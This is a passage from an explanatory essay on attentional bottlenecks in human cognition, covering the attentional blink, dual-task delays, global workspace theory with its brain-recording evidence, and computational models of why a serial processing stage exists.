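Howard Bowman and Brad Wyble developed this idea into a computational model called "simultaneous type, serial token". A type is the brain's standing representation of a kind of item, such as the letter K. A token is a record of one occurrence of that item. This sense of "token" is unrelated to the units of text that language models process and produce. Two Ks in a stream activate the same type, so the brain needs separate tokens to record that there were two.

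In the model, many types can be active at once, but the system creates tokens one at a time. Detecting a target triggers a short burst of attention, which strengthens the target's type enough to attach it to a token. Until the type is attached, the system suppresses further bursts, so the type of a T2 that arrives in the meantime usually fades before it gets a token. At lag 1, T2 benefits from the burst that T1 triggered, and the system encodes the two together. This fits the finding that people who report both targets at lag 1 often get their order wrong. On this view, the blink helps keep separate events from merging in memory.

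### Several targets in a row

If the second stage can handle only one target at a time, people should often miss the third of three targets in a row. Di Lollo and colleagues tested this in 2005 with three targets of the same category, such as three letters in a stream of digits. The third letter came at lag 2, well within the usual blink, yet people reported it about as well as the first. When a digit replaced the middle letter, the blink returned, even though people had one fewer letter to remember. Olivers and colleagues extended the result to four targets in 2007.

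Di Lollo and colleagues concluded that the blink is a temporary loss of control. To find letters among digits, people set a mental filter that lets letters through. A central process maintains this filter but can't do so while it is processing T1. During that time, another letter doesn't disrupt the filter because it matches the current setting, but a digit does, and resetting the filter takes time. Olivers and Meeter later proposed a simpler gating mechanism. Each target boosts attention, and the boost peaks on the next item. If that item is a distractor, it triggers strong inhibition that blocks the items after it. Neither account requires a stage that is too full to admit T2.

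Defenders of a capacity limit found that performance can suffer even in unbroken runs of targets. Dux, Asplund and Marois reported in 2008 that when something drew extra attention to the first target in a run, people did worse on the third, as expected if the targets share a limited resource. Nieuwenstein, Potter and Theeuwes then removed the distractors between two letters. People still showed a blink with only a blank interval between the letters, so a distractor isn't needed to trigger it. The blink became much weaker when further targets filled the interval.

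In *Attentional Episodes in Visual Perception*, Wyble, Potter and colleagues presented a revised type-token model that accounts for both sets of results. In the model, new targets sustain attention, while encoding earlier targets suppresses it. Attention therefore continues through an unbroken run of targets, but after any gap, filled or blank, it is suppressed until encoding ends. In their experiments, people reported more letters from four consecutive targets than from four targets with distractors in between, but were worse at reporting the order of the consecutive ones.

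If this is right, the bottleneck limits separate episodes more strictly than items, so "one thing at a time" could mean one episode containing several items. Someone can take in several letters as a single event, up to the ordinary limits of memory, and lose track of which came first, but has difficulty starting a second event a fifth of a second later. The finding by Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues that attention still seems to engage with T2 fits poorly with both this model and the gate theories, which attribute the blink to weakened attention to T2.

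### Losing an item and delaying it

Dehaene proposes that the delay in two-task (PRP) experiments may come from the same kind of wait. In the example above, T2 at lag 2 waits 300 ms for the second stage. The person misses T2 if the next item overwrites its trace during the wait, but if nothing follows T2, the trace lasts and the person reports it late. Masking has roughly this effect, since most of the blink disappears when T2 is the last item and nothing masks it.

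The blink also involves some delay. In a 2008 experiment by Vul, Nieuwenstein and Kanwisher, which Dehaene describes, people had to report letters that appeared inside a circle. During the blink, they got fewer second letters right, and the letters they reported instead tended to come from later in the stream and from a wider range of positions. They seem to have selected a letter after the right one had gone.

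In a 2001 chapter, Eric Ruthruff and Harold Pashler examined whether a single limit could explain both effects. Both effects last for a few hundred milliseconds, and each kind of task can disturb the other, which supports this idea. Pierre Jolicœur found that a quick choice about a tone makes people worse at reporting a masked letter soon afterwards, and a harder choice makes them worse still. With Roberto Dell'Acqua, he found that memorising briefly shown letters slows the response to a later tone. Choosing a response and storing an item for report thus seem to share some limit.

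Other evidence suggests that the blink and the PRP delay reflect separate limits. In the standard blink experiment, people answer without time pressure after the stream has ended, so a bottleneck in response selection alone can't explain why they miss T2. The blink also depends heavily on masking T1, whereas the PRP delay occurs without a mask. Perhaps the strongest evidence is Pashler's green-T experiment. The tone task should have occupied the central stage while the mask destroyed the display, but it barely affected the search.

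A central stage that both chooses responses and stores items for later report could explain most of this. Deciding whether a green T is present may need less storage than naming an unknown letter, which would explain Pashler's result, though this is a guess. The stage would still have to wait for recognition to finish, and Lien and colleagues found signs that recognition itself can suffer. In their PRP experiment, which Guida and colleagues review, people responded to a tone with a foot and then indicated by hand whether a word was related to an earlier one. When the word came soon after the tone, its N400 was smaller and later. Vachon and Jolicœur found that such effects and the delay in responding disappeared when people did not have to switch tasks between the stimuli. Preparing a new task may therefore cause some of the interference in both kinds of experiment, in addition to any caused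 by a shared stage. Marti and colleagues later obtained a delay and a blink within one task, while recording brain activity.

### The blink in infants

Infants cannot report what they saw, so researchers infer it from where the infants look. In *Dynamics of the attentional blink in preverbal infants*, Leroy, Naik and colleagues (2026) showed infants of about four months a teddy bear in the middle of a screen. A face appeared on one side and a scrambled face on the other 400, 800 or 1,200 ms after the bear. The face came back later, so an infant who had noticed it the first time could look to the correct side. The researchers also measured pupil size and the brain's response to a flickering background.

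At an interval of 400 ms, the infants missed the face. At 800 ms they detected it only on the left, probably because the right half of the brain, which receives the left side of the view, is better at processing faces. They needed 1,200 ms to detect it on the right. Even at the longer intervals, infants were more likely to miss the face on trials when their brain response showed deeper engagement with the bear, although the images were identical. Leroy and colleagues see this as support for a global workspace in early infancy, with slower dynamics than in adults.

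Young infants are also slow to look away from an object that interests them, which could explain why they miss the face without appealing to a workspace. The pupil measurements only partly answer this objection. On trials when the infants did not move their eyes, their pupils still responded to the face only at the longest interval, but an infant's attention may stay on the bear for the same reason its gaze does.

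Studies of older infants broadly agree that the blink exists before speech, but not on when it begins. Hochmann and Kouider (2022), in *Acceleration of information processing en route to perceptual awareness in infancy*, found it at 5 and 8 months and showed that it shortens with development. Lee, Tsurumi and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional blink in infants under 7 months*, found no blink at 5 to 6 months. In their streams, at 100 ms per item, infants younger than 180 days could not identify even a single face, so there was no baseline against which to measure a drop for a second target. Infants of 7 to 8 months can handle faster streams. Tsurumi, Kanazawa and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional Blink in 7- to 8- Month-Old Infants*, report that they missed the second face at a gap of 200 ms and identified it at 800 ms. Tsurumi and colleagues call this comparable to adults, but they tested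 only those two gaps, so the infants' blink could have lasted anywhere from just over 200 ms to nearly 800 ms.

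## Brain recordings and subjective reports during two tasks

Behavioural experiments can show that people respond late to a second stimulus or fail to notice it, but not how far the brain processes it in the meantime. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the accompanying magnetic fields, track the brain's response to a stimulus millisecond by millisecond. When researchers average many trials, the response appears as a series of waves. Those in the first 200 ms come mostly from sensory areas. A large positive wave called the P3 appears a few hundred milliseconds after the stimulus, and its later part is called the P3b.

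Dehaene and his colleagues ran most of the experiments below to test the workspace theory's prediction that interference between two tasks will delay or eliminate only the late brain waves evoked by the second.

### From many processors to one conscious content

Dehaene and Naccache hold that a mental process can run unconsciously if the brain already has a suitable chain of circuits for it, however complex the computation. Recognising a face takes a great deal of computation, but the brain has dedicated circuits for it. Working out 21 − 8 takes far less computation but requires conscious effort because it isn't automatic. Many unconscious processes can run at once, as long as they don't place contradictory demands on the same circuit.

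A new task, such as pressing a left-hand key for a high tone, requires a temporary link between circuits that don't normally communicate. In the theory, "workspace neurons" with long-distance connections provide this link. They connect systems for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention, and whatever they represent is available to all five. People can describe what they are conscious of because the connected systems include those for speech. Workspace neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain, but the workspace has no fixed borders, since circuits join and leave it from moment to moment.

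In *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) explain that a stimulus reaches consciousness only if it activates sensory areas strongly enough and attention amplifies that activity. In their simulations, activity above a certain threshold amplifies itself until it has spread through the whole network, while slightly weaker activity soon dies out. They call the sudden spread "ignition", and it determines whether the stimulus is seen. As an illustration, suppose the threshold is 10 units and feedback doubles the distance from it every 50 ms. Activity that starts at 11 then grows to 12, 14, 18 and 26 within 200 ms, whereas activity that starts at 9 falls to 8, 6 and 2 and disappears.

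Masking experiments also show a fairly sharp threshold for perception. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, note that people fail to perceive a flashed stimulus unless about 50 ms pass before the mask. In workspace models, this delay is needed because loops between brain areas take time to become self-sustaining.

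A threshold explains why a stimulus either enters the workspace or stays out, but not why only one can enter at a time. In a network that spans much of the brain, two groups of neurons might ignite simultaneously. The theory therefore also needs competition, in which content that occupies the workspace neurons prevents other content from recruiting them. Experiments with two tasks mainly test this part of the theory.

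A stimulus can stay unconscious because it is subliminal or because it is preconscious. A subliminal stimulus is too weak to cross the threshold, even if the person attends to it. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough, but the person is attending to something else or the workspace is already occupied. Local loops can keep it active for a few hundred milliseconds, so it may still enter the workspace late, as in the PRP, unless a mask erases it first, as in the attentional blink.

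### Seen and missed words

In 2005 Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene recorded EEG during the blink. Participants watched a rapid stream of letter strings in which T1 was OXXO or XOOX and T2 was a number word such as "cinq", French for "five". Afterwards they identified T1 and rated how visible the word had been. Dehaene emphasises that the ratings were mostly at the two ends of the scale. When people missed the word, their ratings were as low as when the stream contained no word.

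The first two waves, at 96 and 180 ms after the word, were the same whether people saw it or missed it. The responses diverged suddenly at about 270 ms. Two late positive waves, at 436 and 576 ms, were strong when people saw the word and largely absent when they missed it. But a wave at about 350 ms appeared in both cases, so the brain continued to process missed words after the responses had diverged.

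The sudden divergence fits ignition, and the stimulus and hand movements can't explain it because both were similar on seen and missed trials. But the researchers sorted the trials by what people reported, and only someone who sees a word can also hold it in memory and judge how clear it was. The late waves could therefore come from seeing the word, remembering it or judging its clarity.

### Postponing the late wave

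In 2008, Sigman and Dehaene looked for a similar division in the PRP. Participants indicated with the right hand whether a number was larger or smaller than 45, and with the left hand whether a tone was high or low. The number came before the tone or at the same time. The researchers used SOAs of 0 and 300 ms, at which the tasks should interfere with each other, and 900 and 1,200 ms, at which they should not.

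| SOA (ms) | Response to the tone, from the start of the number (ms) | Response to the tone, from the start of the tone (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 990 | 990 |
| 300 | 1,042 | 742 |
| 900 | 1,420 | 520 |
| 1,200 | 1,680 | 480 |

Presenting the tone 300 ms earlier brought the response forward by only about 50 ms when the tasks overlapped, but by 260 ms when they didn't. The N1, an early brain wave evoked by the tone, came at the same interval after the tone at every SOA. The P3 followed the pattern of the response times, hardly moving between the two short SOAs but moving with the tone between the two long ones. The waves for the number task stayed the same at every SOA.

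Another group did the same tasks during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The auditory cortex responded to the tone without delay, but activity in a network of parietal and prefrontal areas was delayed. Many of these areas were also active when people did either task alone, as expected if the tasks compete for them.

The first task weakened the brain's early response to the tone but did not delay it. The N1 was about a quarter smaller at an SOA of 300 ms than at 1,200 ms. At long SOAs, a P3-like wave appeared before the tone sounded, apparently because people had finished the first task and begun to prepare for the second. Preparation, as well as an empty workspace, may therefore contribute to the benefit of a long SOA.

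An earlier experiment, reported in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* (Sigman and Dehaene, 2006), shows how the brain might decide which task to do first. It used the same two tasks but made their order unpredictable and let people respond in either order. When both stimuli came at the same time, people almost never responded to both at once, with the two responses less than 150 ms apart on only 0.8% of trials.

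Sigman and Dehaene then made the number task harder in two ways. Spelling out the number slowed perception and made people more likely to answer the tone first. It shifted by 38 ms the SOA at which people were equally likely to do either task first. Using numbers close to 45 made the comparison harder and slowed responses even more than spelling did, but had no reliable effect on which task people did first. So the order seems to depend on which stimulus people finish perceiving first, as it would if perceived stimuli compete for a central stage.

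Responses to the first task also slowed at short SOAs, unlike in the 2008 experiment. When people answered the tone first, they took 1,142 ms on average at SOAs below 300 ms and 964 ms at longer ones. A purely passive queue would not slow the first task. Sigman and Dehaene attribute such delays to active control, which has to set up one task and later disengage from it.

Work outside Dehaene's laboratory broadly supports the view that sensory processing is parallel and a central stage is serial. In the two-task experiment by Yue and colleagues, a computer could identify activity specific to each task from fMRI recordings. According to Vanderbilt University, where the group works, the tasks ran largely in parallel in early sensory areas but serially in a network of frontal and parietal areas. The group places the bottleneck at the choice of response and explains it without a theory of consciousness.

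*Temporal dynamics of dual-task interference in the brain* (2025) describes an EEG experiment in a driving simulator, in which people judged a tone and then changed lanes. When the tone came shortly before the signal to change lanes, drivers reacted to the signal more slowly. In a statistical model of the reaction times, the delay arose both in the decision and in the processes after it. The delay in these later processes doesn't fit the standard model, in which only the central stage has to wait.

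### Delay and loss in one experiment

Most comparisons of the PRP delay and the blink use different people and different tasks. Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, produced both effects with the same stimuli. Participants heard a tone during a stream of letters and quickly indicated whether it was high or low, then indicated whether a Y or a Z had appeared. The target letter came 100, 200, 400 or 900 ms after the tone. On some trials there was no target, and participants were to skip the second response. If they skipped it when a target had appeared, the researchers counted the target as missed.

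People often responded late to the letter when it came soon after the tone, and sometimes did not respond at all. Between gaps of 200 and 100 ms, each millisecond cut from the gap added about a millisecond to the second reaction time. The correlation between the two reaction times was 0.62 at a gap of 100 ms and 0.18 at 900 ms. People also missed more letters after a slow response to the tone, except at the longest gap. The time spent on the first task thus helped to predict both late and missed responses to the letter, as expected if the letter's trace fades before the second task can be processed.

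The MEG recordings showed four responses that were larger for target letters than for other letters. The responses at about 270 and 350 ms kept their timing when the tone task was under way. The responses at about 430 and 550 ms came later when people responded late, and were much weaker when people missed the letter. These two also depended most on how long the first task took. The last response involved large areas of the frontal cortex.

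Even when people missed a letter, the brain response at 270 ms was slightly larger for a Y or Z than for a letter outside the target set. Only the instructions distinguished Y and Z from other letters, so the brain was apparently still applying them to a letter the person never reported. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a missed target never gets the attention it needs, because some extra processing of the target began on time even though the person did not report it.

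The MEG analysis covered only ten people. The researchers left out six of the 18 with usable behavioural data because they missed fewer than 10% of letters at the shortest gap, which gave too few missed trials to analyse. These six still responded late to the letter, so a busy central stage doesn't always lead to a miss. Misses are also ambiguous, because a person who saw a letter faintly, or forgot it before responding, would leave the same record as one who never became aware of it.

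Marti and colleagues argued against sharing because it should have lengthened the late responses. The late responses to the letter were delayed but lasted no longer, and the tone task was unaffected. The group's next study modified this conclusion.

In *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* (2015), Marti, King and Dehaene trained classifiers, which are computer programs, to recognise patterns of brain activity from the two tasks. One classifier distinguished target letters from other letters, and another distinguished answering the tone from merely listening to it. They trained a separate version of each for every moment of a trial, using trials with the longest gap, where the tasks did not interfere. They then tested when the same patterns appeared on trials with shorter gaps, which shows whether a processing step starts later, lasts longer or disappears.

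The two tasks ran in parallel for several hundred milliseconds. After about 500 ms, each began to affect the other's timing. The late steps of the first task became shorter, while those of the second came later or lasted longer. When people missed the letter, the first task proceeded as if there had been no second task. Marti, King and Dehaene concluded that their results contradict resource sharing but also show the serial model to be incomplete. The serial model allows the second task to wait for the first, but it does not explain why a waiting task would make the first one finish early. The long overlap agrees with den Otter and colleagues' finding that the second task often begins before the first is complete.

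*Discrete and continuous mechanisms of temporal selection in rapid visual streams* (Marti and Dehaene, 2017) used a similar method to track how the brain processed each picture in a rapid stream of 12. Participants had to report the picture inside a green frame. The brain at first processed all 12 pictures in parallel and in the same way. From about 150 ms, attention gradually amplified visual areas' responses to several pictures shown close in time to the frame. At around 370 ms, the brain selected one picture in an all-or-none way, and this selection matched what participants reported, including their mistakes.

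### What people notice of the wait

If the second stimulus has to wait outside the workspace, people should not notice it waiting. Corallo, Sackur, Dehaene and Sigman tested this in 2008 by asking people after each trial to estimate how long they had taken to respond. With one task, the estimates followed the true reaction times well, and people noticed that comparing two close numbers took them longer. With two tasks, they still estimated the first reaction time well, but their estimates of the second stayed the same at every SOA, although the true time was much longer when the stimuli came close together.

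The earlier numerical example shows how this could happen. At an SOA of 50 ms, the second response took 550 ms, but the central stage became available only 250 ms after the second stimulus. If people became aware of the stimulus at that point, they would experience only the remaining 300 ms. At an SOA of 300 ms, the response took 400 ms and the stimulus entered the central stage after 100 ms, so they would again experience 300 ms. Their estimates would omit the wait because it ended before they became aware of the stimulus.

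In 2010 Marti, Sackur, Sigman and Dehaene asked more detailed questions. Participants heard a tone, then saw a single letter, and answered four questions after each trial. They estimated their reaction times and indicated whether they had had free time between finishing the tone task and seeing the letter, or whether the letter had arrived before they finished. The researchers used the answers to reconstruct how each trial had seemed to the participant. People noticed free time when they had it, and were fairly accurate about when they finished the tone task. But when the letter had appeared during that task, they placed its arrival at or after the end of the task, and so didn't notice the delay before they processed it.

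These results connect the bottleneck to awareness more directly than reaction times do. Participants' reports suggest that they become aware of the letter only when the first task no longer occupies the central processing stage. If the PRP only delayed the choice of response, they might instead see the letter at once, know that they were not yet dealing with it, and remember the delay.

Donna Bryce and Daniel Bratzke proposed a different explanation in 2014, that estimates of reaction time in two-task experiments reflect how difficult a task felt, not the timing of the mental steps. A delay in processing a tone or a letter may not make it feel harder to deal with. The estimate would then stay the same at every SOA even if the person had been aware of the stimulus all along. On this view, the accurate estimates in single tasks don't show that people can time their own thoughts, because harder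 comparisons both take longer and feel harder.

How difficult the tasks felt could explain the constant estimates, but it less naturally explains why people misjudged when the letter appeared. They were asked about timing, and a delay in processing the letter doesn't make it harder to see. However, they still answered from memory after the trial and had to compare two events. Someone busy with the tone might see the letter immediately but form no clear memory of when it appeared, and later assume that it came after the work they remember.

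Dehaene himself gives a reason to be cautious about the introspection results. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he holds that the brain reconstructs the subjective timing of an event, which need not match physical time. In experiments on apparent motion, for example, a spot of one colour disappears and a spot of another colour appears nearby. People can see one spot moving and changing colour on the way, although the brain had no information about the second colour until the second spot appeared. If the brain can assign times in retrospect, it could also assign a late time to a letter that the person saw early. The introspection results would then show only that people have no access to the wait afterwards, not that they were unaware of the letter during it.

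### Becoming aware of a stimulus after it has gone

The workspace account requires the brain to hold an unnoticed stimulus and bring it to awareness later. In 2013, Sergent and colleagues tested whether a cue could make this happen without a second task. They flashed a faint striped pattern for 50 ms, at a contrast that let people identify its orientation about 80% of the time. A brief cue then drew attention to where the pattern had been or to somewhere else. When the cue was at the right place, people detected the pattern better, judged its orientation more accurately and rated it as more visible.

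An independent group replicated the effect in 2016, and later work extended it to sounds. Because accuracy improved, the cue must have helped people use information that was still in the brain, rather than only encouraging them to say yes. The visibility ratings suggest that the cue also changed what they were aware of.

Alternatively, the person may have had a faint experience of the pattern from the start, and the cue may have preserved it long enough for a confident report. The same disagreement arose over the late tone in Sperling's letter experiment. On either reading, the finding supports a buffer from which attention can retrieve a stimulus, an essential part of the explanation of the PRP, but it doesn't by itself show that the buffer's contents are unconscious.

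### Does the queue limit awareness or the choice of response?

Marti and colleagues suggest that serial processing might one day help to detect conscious perception in patients who can't report it, or in other species. That would work only if this kind of serial processing occurs where conscious access does. If it comes from choosing responses, a system might process serially for reasons that have little to do with awareness.

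Some evidence suggests that awareness is involved in the bottleneck even when people don't respond to the first stimulus. Marti and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Wong in which people only perceived T1, yet responded late to T2 or missed it. People missed a fainter T2 more often, but its faintness slowed their responses less at short intervals than at long ones, as in the PRP experiments that Pashler reviewed. Both effects are consistent with a single queue, since a fainter stimulus is also more likely to fade while it waits.

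Pashler's finding that a tone task barely impaired the search for a green T is evidence against the theory. Perhaps the tone task occupied the workspace only briefly, or the search was undemanding enough to run without the workspace. But if people can still report a green T while choosing a response to a tone occupies the workspace, the link between the bottleneck and access is weaker than the theory implies.

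It's also possible that people were aware of the second stimulus throughout but quickly forgot it. Marti and colleagues attribute this view to Ned Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, and consider it almost impossible to refute. They reply that it doesn't explain why people in the PRP experiments are aware of the letter but misjudge when it appeared. This reply assumes that those reports are evidence of when awareness began, which Dehaene's own view of subjective time makes uncertain.

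Marti and colleagues hold that training should not eliminate the PRP, even though the workspace theory allows a well-learned process to run without consciousness. They cite a study from their group in which people completed over 10,000 trials, and practice shortened the central stage but did not change its serial order. The theory and their claim about training can both be right if 10,000 trials make a choice faster without making it automatic. But proponents of the theory then need an independent way to tell when a task has become automatic. Otherwise, they could explain a delay that remains by saying the task still needs the workspace, and one that disappears by saying it no longer does.

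### Late waves when nobody has to report

The recordings described so far come from people who had to respond to the stimulus or rate it. To separate awareness from these activities, some researchers use no-report designs, in which people see a stimulus without having to do anything in response. In a 2020 study that included a no-report condition, Michael Cohen, Michael Pitts and colleagues used masks to make pictures either visible or invisible. Visible pictures produced a clear P3b when people reported what they saw, but no P3b when they did not report.

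*P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, a series of modified no-report experiments, likewise found that the P3b did not vary with how clearly people perceived the stimuli. This is weaker evidence against a theory of all-or-none ignition than the absence of the P3b for stimuli that people plainly see, because the theory does not require the P3b to grow with every increase in contrast once a stimulus is conscious.

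There is also some evidence that a P3b can occur without awareness. In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting*, Pitts and colleagues describe a P3b for coloured stimuli that people did not report noticing. It appeared only when the colours mattered for the task, and shapes produced no such wave. They had previously thought that a P3b was a reliable sign of awareness, even if awareness could occur without one. They now suggested that it might be neither necessary nor sufficient for awareness. The result was unexpected and occurred in one condition, so it is weaker evidence than the repeated absence of a P3b when people see something but don't report it.

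This matters for theories of access consciousness as well as theories of experience. Access consciousness is about report and reasoning, but on Block's definition, a person who could describe a picture if asked already has access to it. If the P3b disappears in such a case, it reflects how people use a content, such as storing it or making a decision about it, rather than whether the content is available. The delayed P3 in the PRP could then mean that the second decision starts late, even if the second stimulus was available earlier.

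*Transient Attention Gates Access Consciousness* (2024) defends a link between the P3 and access, but only for rapid streams. In these streams, a target produces little or no P3 when people can't report it, and if they mistakenly report the next item, that item produces a P3 instead. The size of the P3 also depends more on how strongly people perceived the target than on whether they identified it correctly. The paper points out that Pitts's experiments did not use masks. In a rapid stream, a picture is available only briefly, so the brain has to store it quickly or lose it. When there is no mask, a person can be aware of a picture without having to store it quickly.

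This is a reasonable explanation of the experiments without masks, but Cohen, Pitts and colleagues used masks in 2020 and still found no P3b without a report. A defender could answer that the P3b is only one sign of ignition, and that a weaker or shorter ignition might not show up in scalp recordings. Dehaene and colleagues had also objected to earlier studies that drew attention away from a stimulus and then assumed people still saw it. Without a report on each trial, researchers have to infer awareness from other evidence, and some supposedly visible stimuli might have remained preconscious. That objection is weaker when pictures are large, clear and at the centre of the screen.

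### The Cogitate Consortium's test

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a larger test that compared the workspace theory with integrated information theory, which locates consciousness mainly in the back of the brain. The consortium included supporters of both theories, who agreed on the predictions in advance. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded brain activity with fMRI, MEG and electrodes inside the skulls of patients with epilepsy.

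Some results favoured the workspace theory. Activity in the prefrontal cortex carried information about the category of a picture, and frontal and visual areas synchronised in a way that depended on what people were seeing. But the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some other visible features. The theory's supporters had also predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared, because the content of consciousness changes at that moment, but the researchers generally did not find one. Integrated information theory also failed an important test, because the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation it predicted within the back of the brain.

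Defenders of the workspace theory can reply that the task didn't require people to notice when a picture disappeared. If their attention had already moved on, its disappearance may never have entered the workspace. They can also argue that only a sparse set of prefrontal neurons represents each detail, which would make the detail hard to detect with available methods. Both replies are possible, but they make the theory harder to test. The theory's supporters chose the prediction about disappearance themselves, and it fails unless they add an assumption about attention that the experiment did not check.

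Participants in this test saw pictures one at a time, with no competing task, so the results challenge the proposed signs of ignition but do not show whether two contents have to take turns. The evidence for a serial stage does not depend on the P3b or the prefrontal cortex, but the claim that this stage is conscious access depends partly on them and otherwise on reports that people give after the trial.

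## Computational models of why a serial stage exists

Experiments on people show roughly where the serial stage is, but not why the brain has one. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the reason, because the same brain combines hundreds of visual features at once to recognise an object, as Musslick and Cohen point out in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*. The reason matters for the comparison with language models, because psychological findings about people are a better guide to models if both are serial for the same reason.

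### A router between the senses and the muscles

According to the workspace theory, the brain must temporarily link existing circuits to follow a new instruction. *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, including Dehaene, 2010) simulated how neurons might do this, using about 21,000 model neurons and 46 million connections.

In the simulation, signals from two senses each pass through three levels of sensory neurons to a "router", whose neurons link stimuli to responses. A router neuron responds fully only if it receives both a stimulus signal and a signal from "task-setting" neurons, which represent the current instruction. It then accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold and triggers the response, which switches off the neurons for that task.

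The bottleneck arises because the task-setting neurons for different tasks inhibit each other. Suppose the tasks are answering a tone and naming a letter. While the tone task is active, the letter passes through the sensory levels as usual and the highest level holds it in memory, but the router neurons for the letter can't accumulate enough evidence to respond. They do most of their accumulating after the response to the tone is over.

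The simulated network reproduced the main results of PRP experiments, including the finding that a delay in perceiving the second stimulus does not slow the response if processing would have had to wait anyway. When the modellers added a mask after the second stimulus, the network also produced an attentional blink, responding correctly to that stimulus on 49% of trials at an SOA of 50 ms, compared with 90% at 500 ms. Making the first stimulus 10% stronger shortened the first response time from 396 to 318 ms and raised accuracy on the second stimulus at the 50 ms SOA from 49% to 76%. A single mechanism can therefore both delay the second response and cause the second stimulus to be missed, although this network did not reproduce lag-1 sparing.

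The simulation is weaker evidence about why the stage is serial, because the modellers built the inhibition in. They also added neurons that delay the second task until the first response has been made, to match the instructions participants usually receive. Some of the waiting in the model therefore comes from the instructions, as Meyer and Kieras argued it does in people.

Zylberberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why a brain might need such inhibition. One is that the same stimulus can require different responses in different tasks, so two active instructions could trigger contradictory movements. Their simulated tasks did not conflict in this way. They acknowledge that only conflicting tasks strictly need the inhibition, but propose that the brain came to use it for all tasks.

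The other reason is that links might get mixed up. With separate neurons for every link, 1,000 stimuli and 1,000 responses would need a million groups of neurons. It is more economical to represent each link as a pattern across neurons that many links share. For example, four neurons might represent these links:

| Link | Active neurons |
| --- | --- |
| Tone to hand | 1 and 2 |
| Letter to voice | 3 and 4 |
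| Tone to voice | 1 and 3 |
| Letter to hand | 2 and 4 |

Activating the first two links together turns on all four neurons, and so does activating the last two. The resulting activity therefore doesn't determine whether the hand should respond to the tone or the letter. Activating one link at a time avoids this ambiguity.

### Chaining one step to the next

Some thoughts are serial because each step needs the result of the one before. *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots* (Kaj_Sotala, 2019) recounts Dehaene's example of working out 12 × 13 mentally. Someone might multiply 12 by 10, remember 120, multiply 12 by 3, and add the 36 to the 120.

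Alan Turing based his theoretical computer, the Turing machine, on a person calculating with pencil and paper. In slides for a 2006 lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene attributes to Turing the assumption that only one mental object is in awareness at a time. *The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) extended the router along these lines. Its model uses "productions", rules of the form "if memory contains this, do that". In each cycle, groups of neurons accumulate evidence for many productions in parallel. The first group to reach its threshold applies its rule, which may move a hand, shift attention or change what is in memory. The changed memory then starts the next cycle.

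Selecting one winner per cycle may also prevent errors from building up. John von Neumann observed that small errors accumulate over a long calculation when a machine represents numbers as continuous quantities. Suppose a brain represents a count as a level of activity, and each attempt to add 1 adds 1.2. After ten steps the count is 12 instead of 10. If the brain settles on the nearest whole number after every step, the count is 10. Dehaene's *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* (2008) suggests that the conscious workspace may have evolved to solve this problem. It would pool evidence until it reached one definite result, then send that result to other processors. Dehaene called the idea speculative.

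*A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network of this kind could count from one number to another. The network stores the current count and the final number as temporarily strengthened connections. It retrieves a number by making all the number neurons compete until one wins, so it can read out only one value at a time. The modellers set every parameter by hand, so their work shows that neurons could operate this way, but not that a brain would learn to.

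Sackur and Dehaene tested chaining in people (*The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, 2009). Participants added two to a digit, or subtracted two from it, and then compared the result with five. The steps ran in roughly the right order, but the comparison began before the arithmetic was complete, and at first it used the original digit. If the digit was 4 and the instruction was to add two, the correct answer was "larger", but an early comparison of the 4 would favour "smaller". Each operation alone could also work on a digit that participants did not consciously see, but the chain of two could not. This supports a link between chaining and conscious access. However, because the steps overlap, the human Turing machine is less orderly than a real one.

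*A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) simulates the same task with a workspace that holds selected information and routes it to the processors for each operation. Unselected information has only brief, local effects in the model, which is its explanation for the failure to chain unseen digits.

The need to chain steps can't by itself explain the PRP, because naming a letter doesn't require the answer to a tone task. The brain might use the same stage for chained steps and independent tasks, but chaining seems to add its own delay. Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, compared chained tasks with independent ones and found that chaining slowed responses beyond the ordinary delay of doing two tasks in succession.

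### Codes that several tasks share

In Musslick and Cohen's account, tasks interfere because they use the same internal representations, and control prevents this by making them run one at a time. They reject the idea that the brain has a single processor for controlled tasks. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, Cohen compares blaming control for the limit on multitasking to blaming firemen for fires because they are often at the scene.

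The standard example uses the word GREEN printed in red ink. Suppose a small network has one input for the ink and another for the printed word. Both feed a shared speech layer with one unit for "red" and one for "green". At full strength, an input adds 1.0 to the unit for its own colour. To name the ink, control reduces the word input to 0.2, so "red" receives 1.0, "green" receives 0.2, and the network outputs "red". To read the word, control reduces the ink input instead. If the network does both tasks at once, "red" and "green" each receive 1.0, and neither is stronger. If the word were RED, both inputs would activate the same unit and would not interfere. In simulations from 2019, Musslick and Cohen likewise found that the damage from sharing depends on how much the tasks conflict.

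The fact that a person has only one mouth would explain this case equally well. But suppose the person names the ink aloud and indicates the word by pressing a key. The tasks use different inputs and different parts of the body. To choose the key, the network needs the word input at full strength, but that input also feeds the speech layer through the connections for reading aloud. "Red" and "green" again receive 1.0 each. The tasks interfere because of a third task, reading aloud, which the person wasn't asked to do. Musslick and Cohen argue that such indirect sharing can produce the PRP even when two tasks don't directly share a representation.

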